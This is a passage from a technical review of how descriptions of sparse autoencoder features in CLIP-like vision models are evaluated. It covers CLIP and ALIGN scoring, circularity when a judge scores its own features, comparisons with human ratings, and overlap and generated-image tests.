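Raw CLIP and ALIGN scores are not comparable because each model has its own typical cosine for mismatched pairs. Subtracting each judge's control score removes that difference, but the resulting gaps may still be on different scales if one model's cosines vary more than the other's. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that judge's control scores corrects for this.

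In the table below, the CLIP scores and gaps come from the earlier invented example, and the ALIGN values are also invented. The standard deviation of the control scores is 0.025 for CLIP and 0.050 for ALIGN.

| Description | CLIP score | CLIP gap | CLIP gap in SDs | ALIGN score | ALIGN gap | ALIGN gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.250 | 0.070 | 2.8 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 2.8 |
| Train tracks | 0.236 | 0.060 | 2.4 | 0.155 | 0.120 | 2.4 |
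| Wheel | 0.228 | 0.045 | 1.8 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 1.2 |
| Blue | 0.203 | 0.010 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 1.6 |

Every ALIGN score is lower than every CLIP score, but this difference is not evidence about the descriptions. Comparing gaps between the two models can also mislead. For example, "wheel" has a larger gap under ALIGN than under CLIP, but it stands out less from ALIGN's control scores than from CLIP's.

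The two judges' scores agree for "beach" and "train tracks" but disagree for "blue". ALIGN's result suggests that "blue" is a reasonable description and that CLIP is poor at recognising it. A simple average of the raw scores would hide this disagreement and give ALIGN more influence because its scores vary more.

### When the judge is part of what it judges

A CLIP score can be circular in three ways, and ALIGN helps more with some than with others.

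The SAE may have learned from the judge's own activations. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on CLIP's final image vectors and then uses the same CLIP as the judge. An image vector v is then roughly the feature's activation f times its direction n, plus a remainder r, so its dot product with a text vector t is

t · v ≈ f × (t · n) + t · r

A text close to n therefore scores higher on every image where the feature is strongly active, even those CLIP has misread. For example, a feature might respond to both pizzas and signs with the word "pizza" because CLIP places the two close together. The same model could then give "pizza" a high score on the signs. Such a score is useful evidence of what the feature means within CLIP, but weaker evidence that a person would accept the description.

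The model that judges a description may also have chosen it. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on CLIP's image vectors and named features without an explainer. They took frequent single words from web captions, encoded them with CLIP, and looked for the word with the highest cosine to each feature's direction. They point out that every feature gets a best word even if none fits, and that a broad word like "mammal" can match both a cat feature and a dog feature.

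They therefore kept a name only if its cosine was above 0.42 and at least twice the runner-up's, and allowed one name per feature. In one of their SAEs, 140 of 6,144 features passed. The threshold depends heavily on whether the SAE's constant term is subtracted from the word vectors. Subtracting it lowered the cosines of good matches from about 0.5 to about 0.2, but more than 95% of the words kept the same best-matching feature, which is another reason to trust ranks more than raw values.

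Scoring such a name with the same CLIP would reward it for having been selected. Imagine that a researcher instead picks the word with the highest CLIP score on the top-activating images. If the scores of 10,000 unrelated words vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them will on average be about 0.077 above the mean. That is more than the gap of 0.054 that Zhang and colleagues found for real descriptions. (Real words are not independent, so the effect would be smaller.)

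ALIGN is most useful when CLIP scores were used to choose the word. A word that CLIP scored highest by luck should score closer to the control under ALIGN, except where the two models share errors. Human judgment is a better check than ALIGN. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which also uses CLIP to name neurons, had evaluators compare the names of 500 randomly chosen neurons with the ten images that most activated each neuron.

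Finally, the metric may use an encoder from the same family as the model under study. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained versions of CLIP whose own output is sparse, so that no SAE is needed. They measured interpretability with a metric called clarity, the average cosine between pairs of images that activate the same feature:

clarity = average of cos(v_j, v_k) over all pairs of images j and k

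They then averaged over features. The image vectors came from OpenAI's original CLIP. On ImageNet, their two models scored 0.549 and 0.559, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two existing SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The better model beat the dataset baseline by about twice as much as the SAEs did.

A feature that groups images by one of CLIP's mistakes could have high clarity when clarity is computed with CLIP. But the two SAEs were also built on CLIP models, so the choice of encoder doesn't obviously favour Sparse CLIP. Selectivity might favour it, because fewer than 1% of features are active on a typical image in the better model, compared with 2.8% in one of the SAEs, and the images that activate a feature can more easily be similar when there are fewer of them. Recomputing clarity with DINOv2, which learned without captions, would test how much the result depends on CLIP.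 ALIGN's image encoder would be a weaker test because ALIGN is also a contrastive model. Clarity involves no text, so with either encoder it tests whether the feature is interpretable, not whether a description is accurate.

### Labelling CLIP's features with a different CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, avoided using the model under study as its own judge. They trained SAEs with 30,000 features on several versions of CLIP and labelled the features with MobileCLIP-S2, a separate contrastive model. For each feature, they averaged the vectors of its top-activating images and computed

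label score = cosine with the label − cosine with an empty text

The label was the highest-scoring class name in ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images. Subtracting the empty text's score can't change which label scores highest, because that score is the same for every label. It does make zero meaningful, since a negative score means the label fits worse than no text at all.

Some strongly active features, including those for clip art and game renderings, matched no label well. Their meaning is clear, but the list of class names doesn't include it. A low score can therefore result from a missing label, and a second judge using the same list would also give a low score, so its agreement with the first wouldn't show that the feature lacks a clear meaning.

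Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous language and spurious correlations may mislead MobileCLIP-S2. Their experiments with text-image probing show why this matters. Probing uses the cosine between a class name and an image to decide whether the image belongs to the class, and a CLIP score relies on the same comparison.

They looked for images that CLIP ViT-B/16 scored highly for a class the images didn't belong to, flagged the SAE features that contributed an unusual amount to those scores, and inspected them by hand. They found 232 failures of four kinds. They then measured how well CLIP separated real members of the class from the misleading images, using the AUC, the chance that a real member scores higher than a misleading image. The table shows how much the AUC changed with better wording.

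| Cause of the failure | Cases | Template | Longer class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Printed text in the image | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.04, so the benefit of a template alone is uncertain in every case. The longer names clearly helped with words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. A second judge that also receives only the word "crane" can't resolve the ambiguity, so writing "crane (bird)" would be a better remedy. Better wording did not help with spurious correlations, where the judge responds to something that often accompanies the class.

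The failures also persisted in other versions of CLIP, including larger ones and ones trained on different data, although the larger ones did better. This is the closest available evidence on what ALIGN might add, and it suggests that changing a contrastive model's data and size removes some errors but leaves many.

Dreyer and colleagues trained classifiers directly on CLIP's image vectors. These were more vulnerable to spurious correlations than classifiers that used class names, but much less affected by ambiguous words and printed text. A judge that learns from labelled examples therefore makes different mistakes from one that relies on text, as a second judge needs to.

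### Which judge would be more independent?

Another CLIP checkpoint is the least independent second judge. ALIGN is somewhat better because its training data and both its encoders differ from CLIP's. But ALIGN, SigLIP and MobileCLIP all share a basic limitation, because they learned to match images with captions, as CLIP did.

A multimodal language model is a stronger candidate because it can follow instructions and compare several images. Gu and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Terra in this way, with 5,000 pairs of images for each combination of dataset and vision model. But their study and the Flux study both used the same model as explainer and judge, and these should be different models. A judge that seems unrelated to CLIP may also use CLIP to encode its images, since CLIP is arguably the default image encoder for multimodal language models, according to Qin and colleagues.

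Tests that use image generators can have a similar link to CLIP. *CoSy* (2024) uses Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from a neuron's description, and Zaigrajew and colleagues note that CLIP is a component of such generators. If CLIP represents a word incorrectly, the generator may produce the wrong image. *CuRe* notes that many generators were also trained on LAION-2B.

A judge that checks objects separately would have different weaknesses. *GenEval* (2023) checks generated images this way and gives a yes-or-no answer. It agreed with people more often than CLIPScore did on four complex tasks, while CLIPScore was slightly better on single objects and colours.

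Labels from human annotators are the most independent option, because they don't depend on any model's embedding space. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares the features of SAEs trained on CLIP with annotated concepts in bird photographs and everyday scenes. However, a feature for something the annotators never labelled has no annotated concept to match.

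For descriptions of ordinary objects, a researcher could use ALIGN to screen every feature and save the more expensive judges for features on which CLIP and ALIGN disagree. Those judges should also check a random sample of the features on which CLIP and ALIGN agree, because errors the two share would otherwise go undetected.

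## Do the scores agree with human judgement?

CLIP and ALIGN scores are a substitute for human ratings, so the obvious test is to have people rate a few hundred descriptions and see whether the ones they prefer score higher. No published study appears to have done this for SAE features. The available evidence, none of which concerns ALIGN, consists of one small check on SAE descriptions, a larger study of neurons that used a different kind of score, and some research on related questions. It suggests that such scores agree with human judgement when differences are large, but much less when they are small.

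### Sixty descriptions

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had two experts judge whether each of 60 descriptions was correct. Of the 120 verdicts, 75% were positive. They also gave GPT-4o 600 cases, 100 for each type of description. In each case, GPT-4o received an image with the feature's active area highlighted and judged whether the description was consistent with that area. It judged 89% of them consistent.

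The table shows these figures next to the CLIP scores, on the assumption that Zhang and colleagues list the types in the same order for both, with material fourth. The experts' percentages are all multiples of 5, which is consistent with 20 verdicts per type, two on each of ten descriptions.

| Type of description | CLIP score | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 24.4 | 93% | 70% |
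| Object | 24.0 | 84% | 85% |
| Part | 23.5 | 90% | 60% |
| Material | 24.1 | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 20.9 | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 20.3 | 92% | 60% |
| All | 23.6 | 89% | 75% |

(The six GPT-4o figures average 91%, so the printed total of 89% is either a slip or weights the types unequally.)

Across the six types, the Pearson correlation between the CLIP score and the experts' verdicts is 0.38. With only six points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.91, so the true relationship could be strongly positive, absent or negative. Without colour, the correlation falls to 0.02.

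The human figures are imprecise too. Two verdicts on the same description are not independent, so each type has closer to ten observations than twenty. If the experts accept six descriptions out of ten, the real acceptance rate for that type could be from about 31% to 83%. The experts accepted most texture descriptions despite their low CLIP scores, which fits the earlier suspicion that the judge is weak on textures. But the samples are too small to distinguish 80% from 60%.

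Even a precise correlation across types would leave open the main question of whether, within each type, the descriptions that the experts accepted score higher than those they rejected. Zhang and colleagues could check this with data they already have, by comparing the CLIP scores of the two groups.

They also don't report how often the two experts agreed with each other. The percentages are consistent with anywhere from 2 to 30 disagreements among the 60 descriptions. With 30 disagreements, the experts' verdicts would be an unreliable standard for judging any automatic score.

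The overall figure of 75% has a margin of about 11 points, so GPT-4o was probably more lenient than the experts. The difference is largest for colours and parts, at 32 and 30 points. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore cannot replace a person's.

### Five methods, ranked by SigLIP and by people

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They compared five methods of describing ordinary neurons in two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They used 100 neurons from each classifier, which gave 1,000 neuron-description pairs.

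Their score is the Pearson correlation, over 50,000 ImageNet images, between a neuron's activation on each image and whether the image contains the described concept. In the automatic version, SigLIP estimates whether the concept is present. In the human version, crowd workers see the description and 15 images at a time and select the images that show the concept. SigLIP thus replaces the rater across the whole range of activations, whereas a CLIP score covers only the top images, so a good result for SigLIP here does not validate the CLIP score.

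Having three people label all 50,000 images would cost about $600 for a single description. A small random sample would be cheap but nearly useless, because most concepts are so rare that it might not contain a single example. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore favoured images where both the activation and SigLIP's estimate were far from average. They corrected for this by weighting the images, so one with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. In their tests, this method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. They used 90 images and two raters per description, at a cost of $0.72 per description and $720 in total.

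Crowd workers make mistakes. On five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, their answers differed from the ImageNet labels 13% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the two answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. One version uses a prior of 1% for every image. If both raters select an image, the probability that the concept is present is then

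0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

The other version uses SigLIP's estimate as the prior. If that estimate is 50%, the same two answers give a probability of 98%. This version had smaller errors in their tests, but it is a poor check on SigLIP because the result depends partly on SigLIP's own estimate. The table therefore shows the human results with the fixed prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | Transformer, SigLIP | Transformer, people |
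|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

For the transformer, people and SigLIP rank the five methods identically, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. For ResNet-50, the rank correlation is 0.7, because SigLIP places Describe-and-Dissect fourth and people place it second. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect in the human ratings could easily be noise, since those ratings have standard errors of 0.009 to 0.018. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order is stable and that SigLIP is reliable for this purpose. The transformer results support that conclusion, but it slightly overstates the agreement for ResNet-50.

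SigLIP also helped to create the descriptions from the top method, Linear Explanations, so its scores might be biased towards them. The method normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, here limited to one concept, and learns it from labels that SigLIP supplies. People also ranked the method first, so bias can't explain the whole result, but it may have inflated the lead. On the transformer, Linear Explanations scores 61% higher than CLIP-Dissect when SigLIP rates the descriptions and 23% higher when people do.

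The researchers chose the five methods for their good SigLIP scores, taking at most one version of each. People never rated the methods that scored badly, so the study can't show whether SigLIP scored any of them too low.

### From methods to single descriptions

An automatic score can rank methods correctly even if it measures the quality of individual descriptions poorly. Suppose a score equals a description's true quality plus random noise, and the noise has three times the standard deviation of the quality. The correlation between score and quality is only 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32. But averaging over 100 descriptions per method reduces the noise's standard deviation to a tenth. If one method's average quality is one standard deviation higher than another's, the better method will have the higher average score about 99% of the time.

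Conversely, a judge biased towards one explainer's writing style might order each explainer's descriptions well but still rank the two explainers wrongly, however many features the researcher included. Agreement about explainers and agreement about individual descriptions therefore need separate tests, and only agreement about explainers has had a reasonable one.

### Features sampled at different scores

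The closest thing to a test of individual SAE features is a user study by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained an SAE on the output of CLIP's image encoder and, like Zaigrajew and colleagues, named each feature with the word whose CLIP vector was closest to the feature's direction. They then sampled features whose names had high, medium and low similarity, and showed people each feature's top-activating images from three datasets. Participants judged whether the images shared a recognisable meaning and, if so, how accurate the name was.

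Names with a higher cosine tended to be more accurate, which is encouraging because the comparison covers features with different scores. But the cosine involves no images, and the same CLIP model had chosen the names. Rao and colleagues also found that a feature's images became less consistent as the cosine fell, so a low cosine, like a low CLIP score, can reflect an inconsistent feature as well as a bad name.

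Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used CLIP to score descriptions that people had written. The features came from SAEs trained on six vision transformers. Participants saw an artificial image designed to activate the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly and heatmaps of its activity, then wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The score, effectively a CLIP score under another name, was the mean cosine similarity between the description and crops around the most active point of each photograph.

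The median CLIP score for each model lay between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with 0.19 for descriptions paired with another feature's images. In a separate task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Models whose features were easier to locate tended to have higher CLIP scores, with a correlation of 0.84 across the six models. So the CLIP score seems to reflect how well people understand a model's features on average, but six models is a small sample, as were Zhang and colleagues' six types.

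Participants' confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the CLIP score. Colin and colleagues don't say whether they calculated this across models, features or single descriptions, but the six models' medians would give 0.26, so they probably used features or single descriptions. Confidence had a correlation of 0.30 with the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

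Confidence is a weak standard, however. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although they were worst at locating these features and agreed least about what they meant. A low correlation between CLIP scores and confidence may therefore arise because participants judged their own understanding poorly, not because CLIP scored the descriptions poorly.

Colin and colleagues also rescored the 4,470 descriptions with six other image-text models. The rank correlations with the original scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 in their table, though their main text gives a slightly higher range. The models' scores thus correlated far more strongly with one another than with the confidence of the people who wrote the descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that image-text similarity is only a practical substitute for the truth about a feature. Nobody in the study judged whether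 CLIP had scored a description correctly.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, for vision SAE features, scores from the language model Gemma correlate with scores from people. Its authors knew of no earlier check of this kind for vision. Their method uses image captions and a language model instead of a contrastive judge, and the table comparing the two sets of scores covers only two features.

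### Captions, image sets and speech

Much of the confidence in CLIP scores comes from image captioning. Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with human ratings on several datasets using Kendall's tau, which reflects how often two measures put a pair of items in the same order. On one dataset, where people rated captions from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (no errors), CLIPScore reached 0.512. Ignoring ties, it ordered about three in four pairs the way people did. The best earlier metric reached 0.501 and, unlike CLIPScore, needed reference captions.

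Such datasets contain many captions that have nothing to do with the image, which makes it easier for a score to agree with human ratings. Feature descriptions vary less in quality because the explainer usually writes about something in the top images. A correlation of 0.7 between a score and human ratings falls to about 0.44 when the range of scores is half as wide, even though the scoring model is no worse.

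Another of Hessel and colleagues' tests shows the same effect. For pairs of captions, they counted how often CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most people preferred:

| Captions compared | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| A correct and a wrong human caption | 99.3% |
| A human and a machine caption for the same image | 96.4% |
| Two machine captions for the same image | 70.4% |
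| Two correct human captions | 56.5% |

Choosing between two reasonable explainers' descriptions of the same feature is closer to the last two rows than to the first. (The people in this test compared the captions with a reference caption and never saw the image, which may have lowered agreement when both captions were correct.)

CLIPScore's rankings of captioning systems were also in fair agreement with human judgements, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 on two human measures, but the comparison covered only 12 systems. However, *GenEval* later found that for images generated from complex prompts, CLIPScore agreed with people less often than separate object checks did.

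The size of the difference also matters in a study of image sets. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score, the average similarity between the DINOv2 vectors of pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. People answered 1,000 questions, with three answers to each, about which of two sets of images focused more on a single concept. The majority agreed with the score on 79.0% of the questions.

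Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. If the questions were spread evenly over these differences, the lowest group had about 110 questions, too few to distinguish 55.7% from guessing. Small differences may be usual for some SAEs. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, SAEs trained on image patches have MonoSemanticity scores between 0.0004 and 0.106, so almost any two scores would differ by less than 0.1. The study involves no descriptions, so its result bears on feature interpretability, not description accuracy.

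The most detailed comparison of human and CLIP judgements comes from research on child development. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how often young children see what people around them are talking about. They used CLIP ViT-B/32, the same version as Zhang and colleagues, to compare speech with video from cameras on the children's heads. To validate the scores, they chose 732 pairs of a video frame and an utterance from five bands of CLIP score, and asked 80 people to match a frame to one of four utterances, or an utterance to one of four frames.

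People were right about half the time when the pair's cosine was 0.25. Their accuracy rose with the score, but much more gradually than CLIP's on the same questions. CLIP was almost always wrong on low-scoring pairs, where people were near chance, and almost always right on high-scoring ones.

If the slope of their fitted curve is per unit of cosine, as it appears to be, a rise of 0.054 multiplies the odds of a correct human answer by e^(18.5 × 0.054), or about 2.7. Real and random images differed by the same 0.054 in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, and CLIP's own odds for that difference were about 220 to 1. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it is a good reason not to read CLIP's odds as a measure of how clear a match is to people.

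Tan and colleagues also found high scores where the context fitted but the object was missing. For example, "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly high in a kitchen scene without a fork. A feature description that names something typical of the top images, but absent from them, could score high for the same reason. They found that 0.25 marks the halfway point, but this is not a pass mark for feature descriptions, because they scored everyday speech, which is a very different kind of text.

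### A study that would settle it

In the missing study, people would judge individual descriptions that already have CLIP and ALIGN scores. A researcher could take 300 features, 50 from each of Zhang and colleagues' six types, and have two explainers describe each one. The researcher would then score all 600 descriptions with both CLIP and ALIGN, using images that neither explainer had seen.

The features should come from every level of the CLIP score, as the pairs in Tan and colleagues' study did, because a random sample would contain few very low or very high scores. But oversampling the extremes raises the correlation, so the analysis should reweight the features to match how often each score level naturally occurs, much as Oikarinen and colleagues did with images.

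Raters should judge whether a feature has a recognisable meaning before they see a description of it, because a plausible description can make people see a pattern they would otherwise have missed. One group would look at the top-activating images, with the active areas marked, and judge whether they share such a meaning. A second group would judge the descriptions. If the scores follow the first group's answers more closely than the second's, they mainly measure feature interpretability.

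The second group should see a description and 30 images that activate the feature to varying degrees, including near misses, and say which images the description fits. Their answers give both the description's recall (the share of strongly activating images that it fits) and the correlation between the answers and the feature's activation. Asking for a general rating instead would be a mistake. Tan and colleagues first tried direct ratings from 1 to 5 and found them likely to be noisy, because it was unclear what "alignment" meant.

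A CLIP score might agree well with recall but poorly with the correlation. If the experts in Zhang and colleagues' study saw only images that activate the feature, their judgements reflect only recall.

Multiple-choice questions are an alternative, but they need a control. In earlier studies, people saw examples of strong and weak activation, then chose which of two new images activates the feature. Colin and colleagues repeated this but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which should have left people guessing. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong image.

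Raters' disagreements limit how high any correlation can be. If the answers of two raters have a correlation of r, the average of n raters has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

and a perfect judge's correlation with that average could not exceed the square root of this number. For example, with r = 0.4, two raters give a ceiling of 0.76 and five give 0.88. A CLIP score with a correlation of 0.50 would therefore reach 57% of the possible maximum with five raters and 66% with two. A study that omits the ceiling makes the judge look worse than it is.

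The study needs several raters per description because a correlation across descriptions depends on how precisely people have judged each one. Colin and colleagues found that adding features improved their estimates more than adding trials per feature, but they were estimating an average for each model.

With 600 descriptions, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.56, or a little wider because the descriptions come in pairs. Within a single type, the interval would be about 0.34 to 0.63, which is narrow enough to tell whether the scores work for objects but fail for colours.

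The pairs allow a stricter test because both descriptions of a feature are scored on the same images, so differences between features can't influence the result. The researcher would count how often the description that people judge more accurate also has the higher score. If that happens for 65% of the 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The rate of agreement matters most to anyone comparing explainers, and it could be close to 50% even if the correlation across all the descriptions is high.

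If five raters each label 30 images for each of 600 descriptions, they will produce 90,000 labels. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.06 for 15 images, and at that rate the labels would cost $360. If 15 images take half a minute, that is only $7.20 an hour. Paying the roughly $16 an hour that Colin and colleagues offered would raise the cost to about $800. The question about the images alone would add around $200 at the same hourly rate, if each answer takes half a minute. Features for bird plumage or tumour tissue would need experts rather than crowd workers.

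## Which tests answer what the scores leave open?

People can rate a few hundred descriptions, but an SAE may have more than a hundred thousand features. Researchers therefore need automatic tests for the errors that CLIP and ALIGN scores miss, such as descriptions that are too broad or name the wrong part of the image. Several such tests exist, but each misses some errors.

### Does the description match the active region?

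Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), compares a feature's active region with the part of the image that matches its description. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Ferrando and colleagues use a segmentation model, SAM 2, to mark what the description refers to, and average the IoU over the feature's top five images.

Suppose the striped-wing feature from earlier is active on exactly the 30 patches that show a wing, and the whole bird covers 100 patches. "Bird" then has an IoU of 30/100 = 0.30, while "wing" has an IoU of 1. But "striped wing" also has an IoU of 1, because it covers the same patches. Overlap can therefore show that a description names the wrong part, such as a perched bird for a feature that responds to branches, but not whether a description of the right part is specific enough.

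Large regions also overlap by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40% of an image have an expected IoU of about 0.16/0.64 = 0.25, compared with 0.05 for regions that cover 10%. In Ferrando and colleagues' control experiment, descriptions from genuine steering had an IoU of 0.204 and those from random directions had 0.149, so an IoU needs a control as much as a CLIP score does.

The test requires one segmentation per image, or five per feature. It works better for features that represent objects or parts than for features without a clear outline. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that seems to represent depth, which has no obvious region for a segmentation model to mark.

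### Do pictures of the description activate the feature?

*CoSy* tests a description by generating images from it. If the description is right, these images should activate the feature more than a control set of ordinary photographs does.

One of two common ways to score the result is the AUROC (also called the AUC), which here is the chance that a generated picture activates the feature more than a control photograph does. Suppose three generated pictures have activations of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, and three photographs have 0.20, 0.10 and 0. The generated picture has the higher activation in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

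The other score is the mean activation of the generated pictures. *LINE* (2026), which presents a method for describing neurons in vision models, gives the version that *CoSy* uses:

(mean for generated pictures − mean for control photographs) / standard deviation for control photographs

Dividing by the standard deviation puts features with large and small activations on the same scale. One picture with an extreme activation can still raise the resulting score a lot, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the activations.

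A CLIP score measures whether the description fits images that activate the feature. The generated-image test measures the reverse, whether images that fit the description activate the feature. It is closer to precision than to recall, so it is better at detecting descriptions that are too broad. In the earlier example, 20% of birds and 33% of visible wings were striped. If the generator produces them in the same proportions, and ties count as half a win, "bird" gets an AUROC of about 0.60, "wing" 0.66 and "striped wing" almost 1.

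Testing a description on generated images can fail to show that it is too narrow. If a feature responds to striped wings and every woodpecker has them, "woodpecker" also scores almost 1. Oikarinen and colleagues tested AUC in both directions, and their "inverse AUC" appears to correspond to the test with generated images. In two tests on an image classifier, inverse AUC fell in every case when they made correct labels too broad, but in only 42% and 50% of cases when they made them too narrow.

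Generating pictures is also much slower than computing CLIP scores. If we assume ten pictures per description and two seconds per picture, 131,072 features would take one graphics card about a month, compared with less than three hours in the earlier estimate for CLIP.

### Three explanation methods under four measures

Ferrando and colleagues used all these measures to compare steering, top images and the two combined. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used random ImageNet photographs as the control. Where a cell has two values, the explainer received masked images for the first and heatmaps for the second. Activation is the mean for the generated pictures, not divided by the standard deviation.

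| SAE and method | CLIP score | AUROC | Overlap | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer: steering | 0.186 | 0.675 | 0.211 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3, middle layer: top images | 0.190 / 0.187 | 0.723 / 0.791 | 0.211 / 0.198 | 0.330 / 0.364 |
| Gemma 3, middle layer: combined | 0.193 / 0.189 | 0.788 / 0.838 | 0.216 / 0.203 | 0.461 / 0.505 |
| Gemma 3, later layer: steering | 0.182 | 0.773 | 0.204 | 1.473 |
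| Gemma 3, later layer: top images | 0.188 / 0.187 | 0.782 / 0.857 | 0.194 / 0.186 | 1.453 / 1.609 |
| Gemma 3, later layer: combined | 0.190 / 0.186 | 0.810 / 0.908 | 0.196 / 0.183 | 1.691 / 2.156 |
| InternVL3, middle layer: steering | 0.191 | 0.655 | 0.220 | 0.141 |
| InternVL3, middle layer: top images | 0.199 / 0.187 | 0.768 / 0.775 | 0.224 / 0.201 | 0.187 / 0.183 |
| InternVL3, middle layer: combined | 0.199 / 0.191 | 0.823 / 0.833 | 0.228 / 0.203 | 0.254 / 0.252 |

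On InternVL3 with masks, top images and the combined method tie on the CLIP score at 0.199. But AUROC is higher for the combined method, at 0.823 against 0.768, and mean activation is 36% higher. The share of pairings that the generated picture loses therefore falls by about a quarter, from 23.2% to 17.7%. A researcher with only the CLIP score would conclude that adding steering made no difference.

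On Gemma 3's middle layer with masks, top images score 0.190 on CLIP and 0.723 on AUROC, while the combined method scores 0.193 and 0.788. The two scales are not comparable, so the larger AUROC difference does not by itself show that AUROC is more sensitive. In the control experiment on 1,000 features of this SAE, random directions score 0.179 on CLIP and 0.439 on AUROC, while the combined method scores 0.193 and 0.806. On both measures, the difference between top images and the combined method is about a fifth of the control's gap between random directions and the combined method. CLIP may therefore be about as sensitive as AUROC here, although rounding makes the CLIP fraction uncertain. The tie on InternVL3 is stronger evidence that the CLIP score misses something, because rescaling cannot separate two equal scores.

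Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the combined method is consistently best on all the measures. It is best on AUROC and activation for all three SAEs, but not on overlap or the CLIP score at the later layer of Gemma 3. Steering has the highest overlap there, and top images with heatmaps do slightly better than the combined method on both overlap and the CLIP score.

Which way of preparing the explainer's images scores higher also depends on the measure. Overlap, like the CLIP score, is higher with masks in all six comparisons, whereas AUROC is higher with heatmaps. At least one of these measures must therefore be affected by something other than accuracy.

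### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Overlap is a better test than AUROC for catching descriptions that name the wrong thing, because such a description can still produce a picture that activates the feature. If a feature responds to branches and its description is "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", the generator will draw branches and the feature will activate. Even "perched bird" would probably activate it, because a generator has to draw the bird perching on something. This may partly explain why heatmaps do well on AUROC, although they so often led the explainer to describe a background feature as an animal.

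A correct description can also fail because of the generator, which may be unable to draw a rare plumage pattern or may leave out part of a long sentence. Generated pictures also differ from photographs in ways that affect activation. Ferrando and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.439 with random directions and 0.448 with the directions of other features. This suggests that unrelated generated pictures activate these features less often than random photographs do, so we should expect a useless description to score about 0.44 here, not 0.5. Using pictures generated from other features' descriptions as the control would remove most of this difference.

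Random photographs are also easy negatives. Suppose the striped-wing feature has an activation of 5 on striped wings, 1 on other birds and 0 on everything else. Since only 2% of the photographs show birds, nearly any picture of a bird beats nearly any photograph:

| Description | AUROC against random photographs | AUROC against plain-winged birds | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
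| Striped wing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

Because the feature is weakly active on all birds, the AUROC has lost almost all of its advantage over a CLIP score. Including photographs of plain-winged birds restores that advantage, for the same reason that near misses helped when GPT-5.6-Terra had to predict which of two similar images activated the feature more.

Finally, pooling activations across features can give a different AUROC from computing it separately for each feature. Suppose one feature has an activation of 0.3 on its generated picture and 0.1 on its photograph, and another has 3 and 1. Each has an AUROC of 1. Pooling all four activations lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the first feature's activation on its generated picture is lower than the second feature's activation on its photograph. Ferrando and colleagues don't make clear which method they used, and they report no confidence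 intervals for AUROC.

### Changing one thing in the image

A more direct test changes only what the description names and checks whether the feature responds. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using human annotators' labels instead of written descriptions. They trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 image vectors for two datasets. CUB has bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO has everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

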